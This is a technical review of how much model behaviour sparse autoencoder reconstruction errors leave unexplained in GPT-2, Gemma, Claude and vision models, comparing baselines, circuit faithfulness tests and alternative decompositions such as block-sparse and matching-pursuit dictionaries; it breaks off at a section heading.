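In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. If the SAE's errors were arbitrary, the two changes should affect the model about equally. But in the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), a follow-up study, reports that the result puzzled other interpretability researchers.

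Gurnee measured the change mainly with KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the replacement and is 0 if they are identical. KL divergence also detects changes in the probabilities of the incorrect tokens, which don't affect the prediction loss if the correct token's probability stays the same.

Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Neither did errors that build up over many tokens, because the reconstruction still had about twice the effect of a random change, or more, when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. On many tokens the reconstruction did about as much harm as an average random change, but on others it did far more. Gurnee suspected that SAEs were missing important parts of what the model represents.

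### A fairer baseline

A random direction is a weak comparison because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that GPT-2's activations vary in only 100 of their 768 dimensions, and that only those 100 affect later layers. A random change would have 100/768 = 13% of its squared length in those dimensions, while an SAE's error would have nearly all of it there. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so the error would have almost eight times the effect of a random change of the same length, even if it pointed in an arbitrary direction within the 100 dimensions.

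Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had tried to correct for this by drawing random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They then moved a real activation x toward a random one, x′. But a step in that direction gives

(1 − α)x + αx′

which adds some of x′ and also weakens everything in x. Lee and Heimersheim found that removing the original activation in this way has a considerable effect of its own. They instead used the difference between two other activations, x₁ − x₂, and added it to x at a chosen length. In one version x₁ and x₂ were real activations, and in the other they were random ones with matching covariance.

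With these baselines, most of Gurnee's gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAE reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as the random differences did, regardless of the SAE's L0. The two matched less closely at other layers, so some of the gap may be real. Lee and Heimersheim also relied mainly on averages over about two million tokens, and the pattern was less clear for individual activations.

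Measured against the new baseline, SAE errors no longer appear unusually harmful, but they still do harm. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, half of them with negative signs. GPT-2 is about as sensitive to the SAE's error as to such a difference, which would be surprising if the error lay mostly in directions the network ignores. However, random vectors with matching covariance had nearly the same effect as differences between real activations, so the experiment cannot distinguish missing features from noise that varies in the same directions.

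### Plateaus around real activations

A small error may have almost no effect if later layers can correct it. Theories of computation in superposition predict some correction, since interference would otherwise grow from layer to layer. To look for it, Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations in an early layer of GPT-2 while keeping their length constant. Around a real activation, GPT-2's predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. At that angle, the squared distance from the original activation is 47% of its squared length. The predictions showed no such plateau around random activations.

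One commenter objected that a well-behaved model might produce these results without any superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel also allow for simpler explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on activations unlike those it normally computes. After the work with Lee, Heimersheim was less confident in a second result from the same report, that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to movement toward other real activations. A later study, *Activation plateaus* (2025), proposes a general mechanism to explain where plateaus arise, and suggests that plateaus could help to find features if the two are closely related.

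Plateaus can also test whether SAE latents are a complete description. If a real activation is just a sum of latents, an artificial sum of latents should have a plateau too. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial sums lacked plateaus. Choosing latents with realistic statistics and geometry made the artificial activations behave more like real ones, but the plateaus were still missing. The reconstruction error might contain whatever produces them, or the latents in real activations may occur in combinations that the artificial sums failed to imitate.

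### Loss as training compute

Researchers can also express the damage from an SAE in terms of training compute. They insert the SAE, measure the model's loss, and estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the more familiar measure of loss recovered, which used replacing the activations with zeros as the baseline.

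The two figures are compatible because replacing the residual stream with zeros ruins the model. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2 nats, and that zeros raise it to 13. A score of 98.2% then leaves a rise of 0.018 × 11 ≈ 0.2 nats. If the loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.05), a model with a loss of 2.2 has used less compute by a factor of

(2.2 / 2)^(1/0.05) = 1.1^20 ≈ 6.7

which is about 15% of the original compute. The last improvements in loss are expensive, so even a small rise can undo most of the training.

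The conversion is sensitive to the scaling curve. If instead 1.7 of the 2 nats can never be removed, and only the remaining 0.3 falls with compute, as C^(−0.15), the same rise of 0.2 nats corresponds to 3% of the compute. Few groups have trained the family of models needed to fit the right curve, which may be why such figures are rare. In informal estimates from 2024, most SAEs preserved between 1% and 10% of the compute.

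More recent measurements imply a smaller equivalent reduction in compute, at least for small models. Delisle and Tan measured a rise in GPT-2's loss from 3.96 to 4.04 nats, which corresponds to reducing compute to 67% and 79% of its original level on the two example curves. These conversions are rough, because neither curve was fitted to GPT-2, and they do not apply to larger models. When the loss is already low, the same rise corresponds to a much larger reduction in compute. On the first curve, a rise from 4.5 to 5 nats corresponds to dividing compute by 8, and a rise from 1.5 to 2 corresponds to dividing it by more than 300.

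A model with an SAE inserted may also fail on different texts than a smaller model with the same loss. Part of the damage may come from giving later layers activations unlike those in training, even if little information is missing. Fine-tuning the model after inserting the SAE lowers its loss, which fits this explanation, although the model could also have learned to make up for missing information. These figures are also for one SAE at one layer. Describing a whole circuit takes many SAEs, and their errors can add up.

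When only the size of the dictionary changes, reconstruction error is a fairly good guide to how much the SAE harms the model's performance. With a fixed number of active latents, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the error and the rise in loss. Reconstruction error is less reliable for comparing different models. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that, in the middle layers of larger models, SAEs with the same sparsity can explain more of the variance while preserving the model's behavior less well. It attributes this to the growing variance of the activations. For example, if the variance rises from 10 to 40 while the squared error rises from 2 to 4, the variance explained improves from 80% to 90% although the error has doubled. The log recommends the loss after replacement as the main test of an SAE, and warns against reading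 its results as a limit on interpretability.

### Deleting the errors from a circuit

Loss on ordinary text averages over everything a model does. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a single skill, choosing the right verb form after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like". They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs in every layer of Pythia-70M. The SAEs' reconstruction error was 1% to 15% of the variance. The researchers treated each latent and each error vector as a node in a circuit, estimated its effect on the choice of verb form, and kept the most influential nodes.

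To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. The score, called faithfulness, is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the strength of the preference, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1.

A circuit made of SAE latents and error nodes needed fewer than 100 nodes for most of the performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 for half of it. This comparison favors the SAEs, because an error node counts as one node even though it contains an entire vector. Marks and colleagues therefore tested circuits without error nodes. Without the residual-stream errors, performance was severely limited however many latents the circuit included. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less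 damage. This difference makes sense, because an SAE on the residual stream has to reproduce the combined output of all earlier layers, while one on an MLP output has to reproduce only what that layer adds.

When Marks and colleagues removed a few important latents but left every error node in place, the model lost its ability to choose the verb. The model therefore seems to need both the latents and the residual-stream errors for this task. Marks and colleagues also noticed that the error nodes generally had a smaller share of the effect in circuits built with better SAEs, so better dictionaries could probably capture some of what the model uses in the error.

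### What the deleted errors contained

In 2025, another group examined the same task in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs. They first found that the faithfulness score can become enormous when the full model only weakly favors the correct verb, because the score's denominator can then be close to zero. Keeping only the one-third of prompts on which the model was confident lowered the average score of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

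Replacing the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the errors' effect therefore seems to pass through features that the dictionary contains only in later layers. The errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most. Removing all of them lowered faithfulness to about 0.3, while removing shorter runs of errors in the early layers had little effect.

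The group favored the explanation that several layers build up a feature together. An SAE in an early layer might have no latent for the partly built feature, which would end up in the error, while an SAE in a later layer would have a latent for the finished one. They found ordinary missing features a less convincing explanation, because a dozen SAEs in a row would have to lack latents for the same information about a very common grammatical task. But the restoration experiment does not decide between these explanations. Latents in layer 18 may already reflect whether the subject is singular or plural, and restoring them could supply the answer regardless of what the earlier errors contained.

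A commenter proposed a duller explanation, that the error may only keep the activation familiar to later layers. Without it, those layers receive an unusual input and fail, even if the error contains no information about the sentence. To test this, the commenter suggested removing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. (On ordinary text, Engels and colleagues had found that each part restores prediction quality roughly in proportion to its size.)

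The best reply is that errors differ between prompts in a way that affects which verb the model predicts. Inserting the errors from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular subject pushed the model toward the plural verb. If the errors only kept the activation familiar, those from either sentence should have worked equally well. The commenter agreed that this makes the familiarity explanation much weaker, although the errors could both keep the activation familiar and carry information about the verb.

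Even so, useful information in the error may not come from a missing feature. Suppose that "plural subject" has strength 2 and that the SAE has a perfect latent for it, but shrinkage reduces the reconstruction to 1.8. The error then contains "plural subject" at strength 0.2. Moving this error to another prompt would push the model toward a plural verb, even though the dictionary already has the feature. The experiment shows that the model uses the error, but not whether the useful information is there because a feature is missing or because of the SAE method, as with shrinkage.

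### Why a diagram with error nodes always matches

Anthropic's circuit diagrams treat the error in a similar way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If y is an MLP's true output and ŷ is the transcoder's approximation, the diagram includes both ŷ and the error y − ŷ, which add up to y whatever the transcoder has learned. Even if the transcoder always returned zero, the match would be perfect, because the error nodes would supply the entire MLP output. The match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is correct.

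It also holds only for the prompt in question. Suppose a layer squares its input and the transcoder has learned to double it. For an input of 3, the layer returns 9, the transcoder returns 6 and the error node supplies the missing 3. If the input changes to 4, the layer returns 16, but the diagram keeps the error at 3 and gives 8 + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed latents inside the real model and compared the effects with the diagram's predictions. The two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

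A stricter test is to run the model with the transcoders and no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer model. With their largest set of latents, 10 million in total, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The match improved with more latents. They excluded the easiest prompts by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors can build up across layers in this test because each transcoder receives the imperfect output of the ones before it.

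Error nodes also account for a considerable share of the influence in the diagrams, 39% in the figure that Shi and colleagues cite. They have no incoming arrows, so every path that a researcher traces back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node. The diagrams therefore don't show what causes the error nodes' influence. An error node may depend on a particular word in the prompt, but no arrow connects the two.

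This 39% is an estimate of how much the unexplained part contributes to the outputs under study, which FVU cannot measure. However, it applies to the errors of transcoders, not directly to those of SAEs on the residual stream. It also omits any effect that an error has by changing the model's attention, because the diagrams treat attention to earlier tokens as fixed.

### Large variance with little use

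Variance can be a poor guide to what the model uses, since the model may rely on low-variance directions and make little use of high-variance ones. Braun and colleagues' ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for a direction that had high variance but hardly affected the model after the first token. An end-to-end SAE used only two latents for that direction.

Researchers train end-to-end SAEs by minimizing the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. These SAEs typically have a large reconstruction error but do little damage to the output. Lee and Heimersheim gradually lengthened these errors at layer 6 of GPT-2. The effect on the predictions stayed small up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. The effect of ordinary SAEs' errors followed the curve for the random differences much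 more closely.

A large part of the activation at this layer can therefore change without much effect on GPT-2's predictions. An ordinary SAE's error may still do more harm. An ordinary SAE reconstructs high-variance directions first, whether or not they are useful, so its reconstruction already contains most of the direction with 593 latents. The part left in the error could be more useful than its variance suggests.

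With end-to-end training, a reconstruction can lead to the right output through different steps in the later layers, in which case the SAE's latents would be a poor guide to how the original model works. Braun and colleagues therefore preferred a version that also preserves the activations of later layers. Contrary to their expectations, Lee and Heimersheim found that the latents of end-to-end SAEs did not have stronger effects on the output than those of ordinary SAEs. They suspect that the latents' directions are spread too evenly over the activation space, including parts to which the model is insensitive.

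### Small variance with a large effect

The opposite case comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. To find these directions at a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts:

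J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The researchers multiply J by the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for each token, which gives one direction per token. They then approximate an activation as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths, and call this sum the J-space component. It resembles an SAE reconstruction, but its dictionary is chosen for its effect on the model's words rather than for rebuilding activations.

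The J-space component never explains more than 10% of the variance of the whole activation beyond what random directions would explain. To measure its effect, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token, they swapped the model's choice for another, for example soccer for rugby. They made the swap in three ways, with all changes scaled to the same length: along the J-lens directions, along the J-space component of a separately measured vector for each concept, and along the rest of that vector.

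A second test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. The table gives the share of trials in which each swap worked. A swap counted as working if the new answer was among the model's top five in the first test, or was its top answer in the second.

| | Naming an item | Unspoken step |
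|---|---|---|
| Variance in the J-space component | 6–7% | about 10–15% |
| Swap along the J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Swap along the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Swap along the rest | 5% | 28% |
| Swap along the rest, J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers kept the relevant J-space strengths at their original values throughout the model. Almost all of the remaining effect disappeared, so the rest of the vector apparently worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. An invited commentary on the paper, published alongside one by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

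The naming test is somewhat circular, because the method selects directions for their influence on the model's words. The test with an unspoken step is more convincing, since the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Scaling the changes to the same length also favors the J-space component in the naming test, because the rest of the vector is naturally almost four times as long. But in a related test where the model reported a concept the researchers had inserted, the rest had little effect even at several times the strength.

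A small error in an SAE's reconstruction could therefore be serious. A dictionary that captured everything in a concept's vector except its J-space component would miss only 6% to 7% of the variance, but it would lose most of the vector's effect in these tests. The study did not split activations into an SAE's reconstruction and its error, so these percentages do not measure dark matter.

The model also uses the other 93%. When the researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. In the strongest version of this test, the model failed almost completely on questions that required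 an unspoken intermediate step, but did about as well as before at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. Most of its predictions on ordinary text also stayed the same. An SAE could therefore miss something the model needs for reasoning while barely raising the average loss on such text.

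## Whether other decompositions capture the missing part

The model uses some of what SAEs miss, so researchers have built other tools that might capture it. Their results are also evidence about what the error contains. If a dictionary of planes and surfaces explained much more of the activation than a dictionary of single directions, the error would probably hold features of those shapes. If a better way of choosing latents had the same effect, the problem would be how SAEs choose them. But almost any tool can reduce the error by using more resources, so the comparison is only informative when the tools use the same amount.

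### What has to be equal

A comparison between tools should first account for how many numbers each one uses per token. In GPT-2, an ordinary SAE left 15% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained with 64 active latents, and 11% with 128. A tool that activates 64 pairs of directions uses 128 numbers, so its error should be compared with 11%. If it were compared with 15%, a tool that did no better than the SAE with 128 latents would seem to remove about a quarter of the error.

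A fair comparison also has to account for parameters. A tool that attaches an extra network to an SAE should be compared with an SAE that has a larger dictionary. In Engels and colleagues' fit for Gemma 2 9B, doubling a dictionary of 16,384 latents lowers the FVU from 31.1% to 28.6%. An extra network as large as the original SAE would therefore have to bring the FVU below 28.6% to improve on the larger dictionary.

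Readability is the hardest property to hold equal when comparing tools. A tool that returned the activation unchanged would have no error but would explain nothing. Automated interpretability scores help somewhat, but they are noisy, and even random dictionaries score well on them. Synthetic data allow a stricter check because researchers know the true features and can see whether a tool has found them or only fitted the activations.

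The views imply different results for such a comparison. If the missing part is noise, it has no structure to exploit, so capturing it should take about as many extra numbers as it has dimensions. If it is made of ordinary features, a larger dictionary of any kind should capture them, and a new kind of unit should have no special advantage.

### Groups of directions

A block-sparse dictionary switches small groups of directions, called blocks, on and off together. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed three versions at the AI startup Goodfire and tested them on image models. The reconstruction is

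x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

where D_g holds the b directions of block g and z_g holds b numbers, which may be positive or negative. In two of the versions, the encoder keeps the k blocks whose z_g is longest and sets the others to zero. A block with two directions can hold the whole circle of weekdays. The length of z_g then shows how strongly a day is present, and its angle shows which day.

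An ordinary SAE can also reconstruct a circle exactly, using two of three latents at a time, so it needs two numbers, just as a block does. The block only saves bits in specifying what is active. Suppose that two dictionaries each have 32,768 directions and use 64 numbers per token. It takes about 664 bits to specify which 64 single latents are active, but only about 164 bits to specify 16 active blocks of four directions. The SAE needs more bits because it can activate any combination of latents. For the same reason, blocks have no obvious advantage in reconstruction error when both methods use equally many numbers per token.

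Block-sparse featurizers should be better than SAEs at keeping a shape together, and on synthetic data their advantage was large. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel and colleagues added up points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, then measured how much of each shape's variance the matching block recovered. The three versions averaged 93% to 97%, close to the ceiling of 99%. A TopK SAE recovered about 53%, even though it was scored on its best directions for each shape, using as many as a block had.

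Another method with multidimensional units recovered only 38%, because it represents each activation with a single unit. When the researchers added the contributions of several units instead, recovery rose to 88%. Adding up a few units therefore seems to matter as much as giving them several dimensions.

In the image model DINOv3, the true shapes are unknown. Reconstruction improved whenever the blocks were larger, more numerous or more often active, so Fel and colleagues could not use it to rank the tools. They compared description lengths instead, counting the bits needed to specify which units are active, their values, whatever the units leave out, and a share of the dictionary. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried.

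However, the descriptions only had to be accurate enough for ordinary image tasks. When the researchers degraded the activations, classification and segmentation hardly got worse until about 20% of the variance was gone, and depth estimation hardly got worse until about 10% was gone. They allowed the descriptions that much error, so the count left out the last 10% to 20% of the variance. In language models, that is a large part of the error that sparse autoencoders leave. The result is good evidence that concepts in DINOv3 have several dimensions, but we can learn little from it about dark matter.

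Two further findings support the claim about dimensions. Blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average. In InceptionV1, one block covered all the orientations of a curve, while individual neurons and SAE latents each covered a separate range. But Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be poorly suited to language, where features may be hierarchical or unfold over time.

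Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, came closer to comparing blocks and SAEs with equal resources by matching their parameter counts and how many numbers were active. Their synthetic data had 128 features, half straight and half curved, with four present at a time. Blocks recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average, and the SAE's latents recovered 36%. Grouping the SAE's latents by how they fired raised its recovery to 65%, or to only 59% when the features were correlated, while the blocks stayed at 77%. Between half and three quarters of the gap therefore arose because the SAE had divided the shapes among several latents rather than losing them.

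Blocks also divide shapes, though less often. Some features were split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram made overlapping blocks compete so that only one could represent a given feature, and the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 77% to 90%. A mix of block sizes could have reached a lower loss, but training never reached that solution.

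In real image models, most features were again spread over several blocks. A version that Jerpelea and Ananthram trained jointly on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model of images and text, explained 71% of the variance in DINOv3 and 66% in CLIP. The unexplained 29% and 34% are similar to the errors of ordinary SAEs on language models, though the researchers did not train a comparable SAE to compare against. The evidence so far suggests that ignoring the shape of features makes a description longer and more fragmented, but it gives little reason to think that shape accounts for most of the error.

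### Choosing latents one after another

An alternative is to keep single directions and change how the encoder chooses them. When Engels and colleagues gave finished SAEs a step-by-step search, total FVU fell by only 3 to 5%, but those dictionaries had been trained with a one-step encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, trained the dictionary and the search together. Their matching-pursuit SAE also picks the best match at each step. If d is that latent's direction (of length 1) and r is what remained of the activation before the step, then

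new r = r − (d · r) d

The reconstruction error is what remains after k steps. Each step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, so users can add latents after training without increasing it. Doing the same with a TopK SAE can make its reconstruction worse.

Because the second choice depends on what the first one removed, the search can find features that no single linear reading of the activation would reveal. Costa and colleagues suggest that such features could explain some dark matter. In that case, the activation would still be a sum of directions, but the directions would overlap too much for a one-step encoder to separate.

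Their main results fit this idea. In four image models, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance than other designs at similar sparsity and with the same number of latents. They also had fewer parameters, because the search needs no separate encoder matrix. On joint representations of images and captions, they learned more latents that respond to both, whereas ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each.

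So matching pursuit passes the test on active numbers and parameters, but that doesn't show that it finds the right features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. They included correlations and hierarchies like those expected in real models, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. Of the five designs, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, matched the true features best but explained comparatively little variance.

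A search can reduce the error without finding features. Suppose an activation contains a single feature, with strength 1, that has no latent of its own. Two latents for absent features lie 60 degrees from it, on opposite sides in the same plane. The first step subtracts half of one latent, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.75. The second step subtracts 0.75 of the other, and the squared error falls to 0.19, so the SAE has explained 81% of the activation using latents for two absent features.

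Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found evidence of this by changing the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, which makes the problem harder. The other designs then explained less of the variance, as expected, but matching pursuit explained more, even though its latents matched the true features less well. At least in this benchmark, matching pursuit was using accidental overlaps to fit activations that its latents did not really describe.

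The benchmark also supports the view that the method produces the error. All its features are single directions, so curved shapes cannot explain the failures. Even the best SAEs reached only about 0.88 on a score that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. Simple probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The information was therefore present in linear form, but the SAEs did not separate it cleanly, partly because they had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that SAEs trained on language models also have fewer latents than features.

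The pattern seems similar on a real language model. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) reports impressive reconstruction, but according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the latents did poorly on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful latents are. Training was also slow, taking about 24 hours for 300 million tokens, because the encoder's steps have to run one after another.

Other search methods might keep the advantage without overfitting. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) describes an SAE that revises its whole set of k latents several times, instead of adding one per step. Its tests check whether the right latents are active, with and without added noise, which is a better measure than variance explained. Even a good search can only recover features strong enough to stand out from the interference. For now, lower error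 from a stronger encoder is weak evidence that it has found what ordinary SAEs miss.

### A separate part for what changes slowly

Sun and colleagues' work on dense latents suggests that some of the activation may not be sparse. A separate component could represent the dense part, leaving only the rest to a sparse dictionary. However, a dense component with 300 dimensions would add 300 numbers to the description of every token.

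In language, much of the dense part might be context, such as the topic of a story, which changes slowly from token to token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs handle context badly because they treat every token separately and are designed to use about the same number of features for each. In the two language models they examined, activations varied in more dimensions as the text went on. A weighted sum of the 500 preceding activations could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance, but this figure overstates how predictable the activation is because all 500 weights can be adjusted to fit it.

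Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention module builds the predictable part from earlier tokens, using the current one to decide which are relevant. A sparse dictionary then describes what is left. Lubana and colleagues trained this tool and ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the share of variance that each left unexplained. (BatchTopK is a TopK SAE that shares its budget of active latents among the tokens in a batch.)

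| Text | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 29% | 28% | 27% |
| Web pages | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| Code | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The new tool has a dense code and an attention module that the SAEs lack, which should have helped, but the error hardly changed. This counts against the idea that slow context makes up much of the dark matter, at least in this layer. The error could still contain dense components unrelated to earlier tokens.

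Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, but it organized the explained part differently. In stories, its predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and different across events. In "The old man the boat", the predictable part linked "man" to the rest of the sentence as a verb, while the SAE codes followed the misleading first reading. SAEs mostly reflected the fast-changing part of the signal. Temporal Feature Analysis therefore makes some information easier to see.

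The sparse part of Temporal Feature Analysis may also be harder to interpret. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a single sparse code in which each latent learns how long it tends to stay active. In a comparison on two models, the sparse part of Temporal Feature Analysis had lower automated interpretability scores. The learned timescales agreed with how long the latents persisted, measured over gaps of 1 to 512 tokens. This suggests a dictionary can represent slow features without a separate dense part.

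### Features that interact

An SAE adds up its latents independently, so "surprise" contributes the same vector beside "birthday" as beside "diagnosis". If the network adds something for a particular combination, that part ends up in the error unless the combination has its own latent. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), an AAAI paper, proposes that networks use two overlapping spaces, one to encode the identity of features and one to encode how they combine.

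To capture the combinations, Claflin adds two terms to a TopK SAE:

x̂ = W_dec f + W_lin f + N(sum of fᵢfⱼ vᵢ∘vⱼ over all pairs of latents)

Here f is the list of latent strengths, and each latent has a learned vector vᵢ of 300 numbers. The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, and N turns the result into a vector of the activation's length. The last term is zero unless at least two latents are active. Learning 300 numbers per latent takes far fewer parameters than learning a separate direction for each of the more than a billion possible pairs of 50,000 latents.

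With 1,024 active latents in the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, training all the parts together lowered the error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. The damage to the language model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell by about half. These are the largest gains over an SAE among the tools discussed here, but the combined model is also larger than the SAE. The added terms hold about 32% of its 496 million parameters, so an SAE of the same total size could have had almost 50% more latents.

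Interactions contributed little of the gain. The linear term alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, and adding the interaction term raised the reduction to only 51.9%. The interaction term alone reduced it by 8.6%. In an earlier version, where Claflin trained the extra terms on the error of an already trained SAE, the linear term made up 95.5% of the correction.

The linear term is puzzling, because an SAE already has one. If both terms receive the same latents, then

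W_dec f + W_lin f = (W_dec + W_lin) f

and an ordinary decoder could do the work of both. A large gain from the second matrix would then suggest that the original SAE was poorly trained. Claflin used only 5 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions in most other studies. The paper also mentions an SAE with 50,000 latents and a loss of 0.136, lower than the 0.162 of the combined model, although its settings may have been different. Claflin allows that a much larger SAE might learn some of what the linear term captures. On this evidence, the improvement supports the view that the method produces the error more than the view that SAEs miss nonlinear interactions.

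Claflin also looked for interactions in the model's behavior. When Claflin changed one interaction feature, the difference in effect between formal and informal words depended on whether the words were emotional (p = 0.027). But Claflin had picked this feature from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to those same two properties, so the test needs repeating on features not selected this way. The interaction features were also hard to interpret, since the tokens that activated them most were ones such as "that" and closing parentheses. Even if such a tool captured part of the error, it might break an unexplained vector into units that are also unexplained.

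### Splitting the weights

All the tools so far describe activations. Parameter decomposition, one of the four families of methods in Shi and colleagues' survey, describes the trained weights instead. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices:

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_C

A typical component reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. Training aims to make the components add up to the original weights, keep each one simple, and make only a few of them necessary on any given input to produce nearly the same output. A component that stores the capital of France, for example, could be removed without harm while the model is adding numbers.

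Even if the components add up exactly to the weights, the explanation of a particular token includes only the few components that matter most there, and the rest may each still contribute a little. Suppose a layer has 1,000 components and, on one token, ten of them add perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the other 990 each add a perpendicular vector of length 0.05, they account for about 20% of the squared length of the output. Leaving them out would produce an error as large as that of many SAEs.

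Parameter decomposition therefore moves the unexplained part into the small contributions that a short explanation leaves out and the components that nobody can describe. It could still be an improvement, because its units are parts of the network itself, whereas an SAE's latents belong to a second model. Researchers first demonstrated the approach in 2025 on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it has a much shorter record on large language models than SAEs do. A fair comparison between the two would keep the same number of units from each description, remove the rest, and measure how much the model's loss rises, instead of relying on the SAE's FVU.

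### Neurons as the units

Tigges and colleagues made this kind of measurement with neurons, in a study that accompanies Cammarata's argument against superposition in neurons. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

If the activations followed a bell curve centered on zero, the strongest 7.8% would hold only 38% of the total squared activation, and removing the rest would discard the other 62%. The small rise in loss suggests that real neurons depend much more on a few strong activations.

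Still, 2.9% is not negligible. Starting from a loss of 2 nats, it corresponds to training the model with about 56% or 31% of the original compute, depending on which of the two earlier example scaling curves applies. So the weak activations are not all noise, unless the damage comes only from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs.

The neurons that remain are also numerous. If a token used 200,000 neurons, the strongest 7.8% would be 15,600, while dictionaries with 60 active latents in each of 40 layers would use only 2,400 latents. A fair test would match the number of active units, either by allowing more latents or by keeping fewer neurons. The 2.9% figure does not come from such a test, so it cannot show that neurons capture what SAEs miss.

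The number of neurons would matter less if they were easier to interpret. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because even a rough label such as "geography" would rule out most random text. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description.

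The most relevant test replaced a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing it. The other 27% is a new kind of reconstruction error, between the neuron and its description. This error may grow when descriptions replace thousands of neurons at once, because their errors could add up from layer to layer.

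The descriptions work best for roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations, where Tigges and colleagues also found most of its influence. Most neurons had one main function at these extremes, but some had several unrelated ones. Weaker activations are harder to describe, and the pruning experiment shows that the model makes some use of them. The experiment doesn't test attention, because the pruned model still runs it in full.

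## Whether the missing part can be put into words

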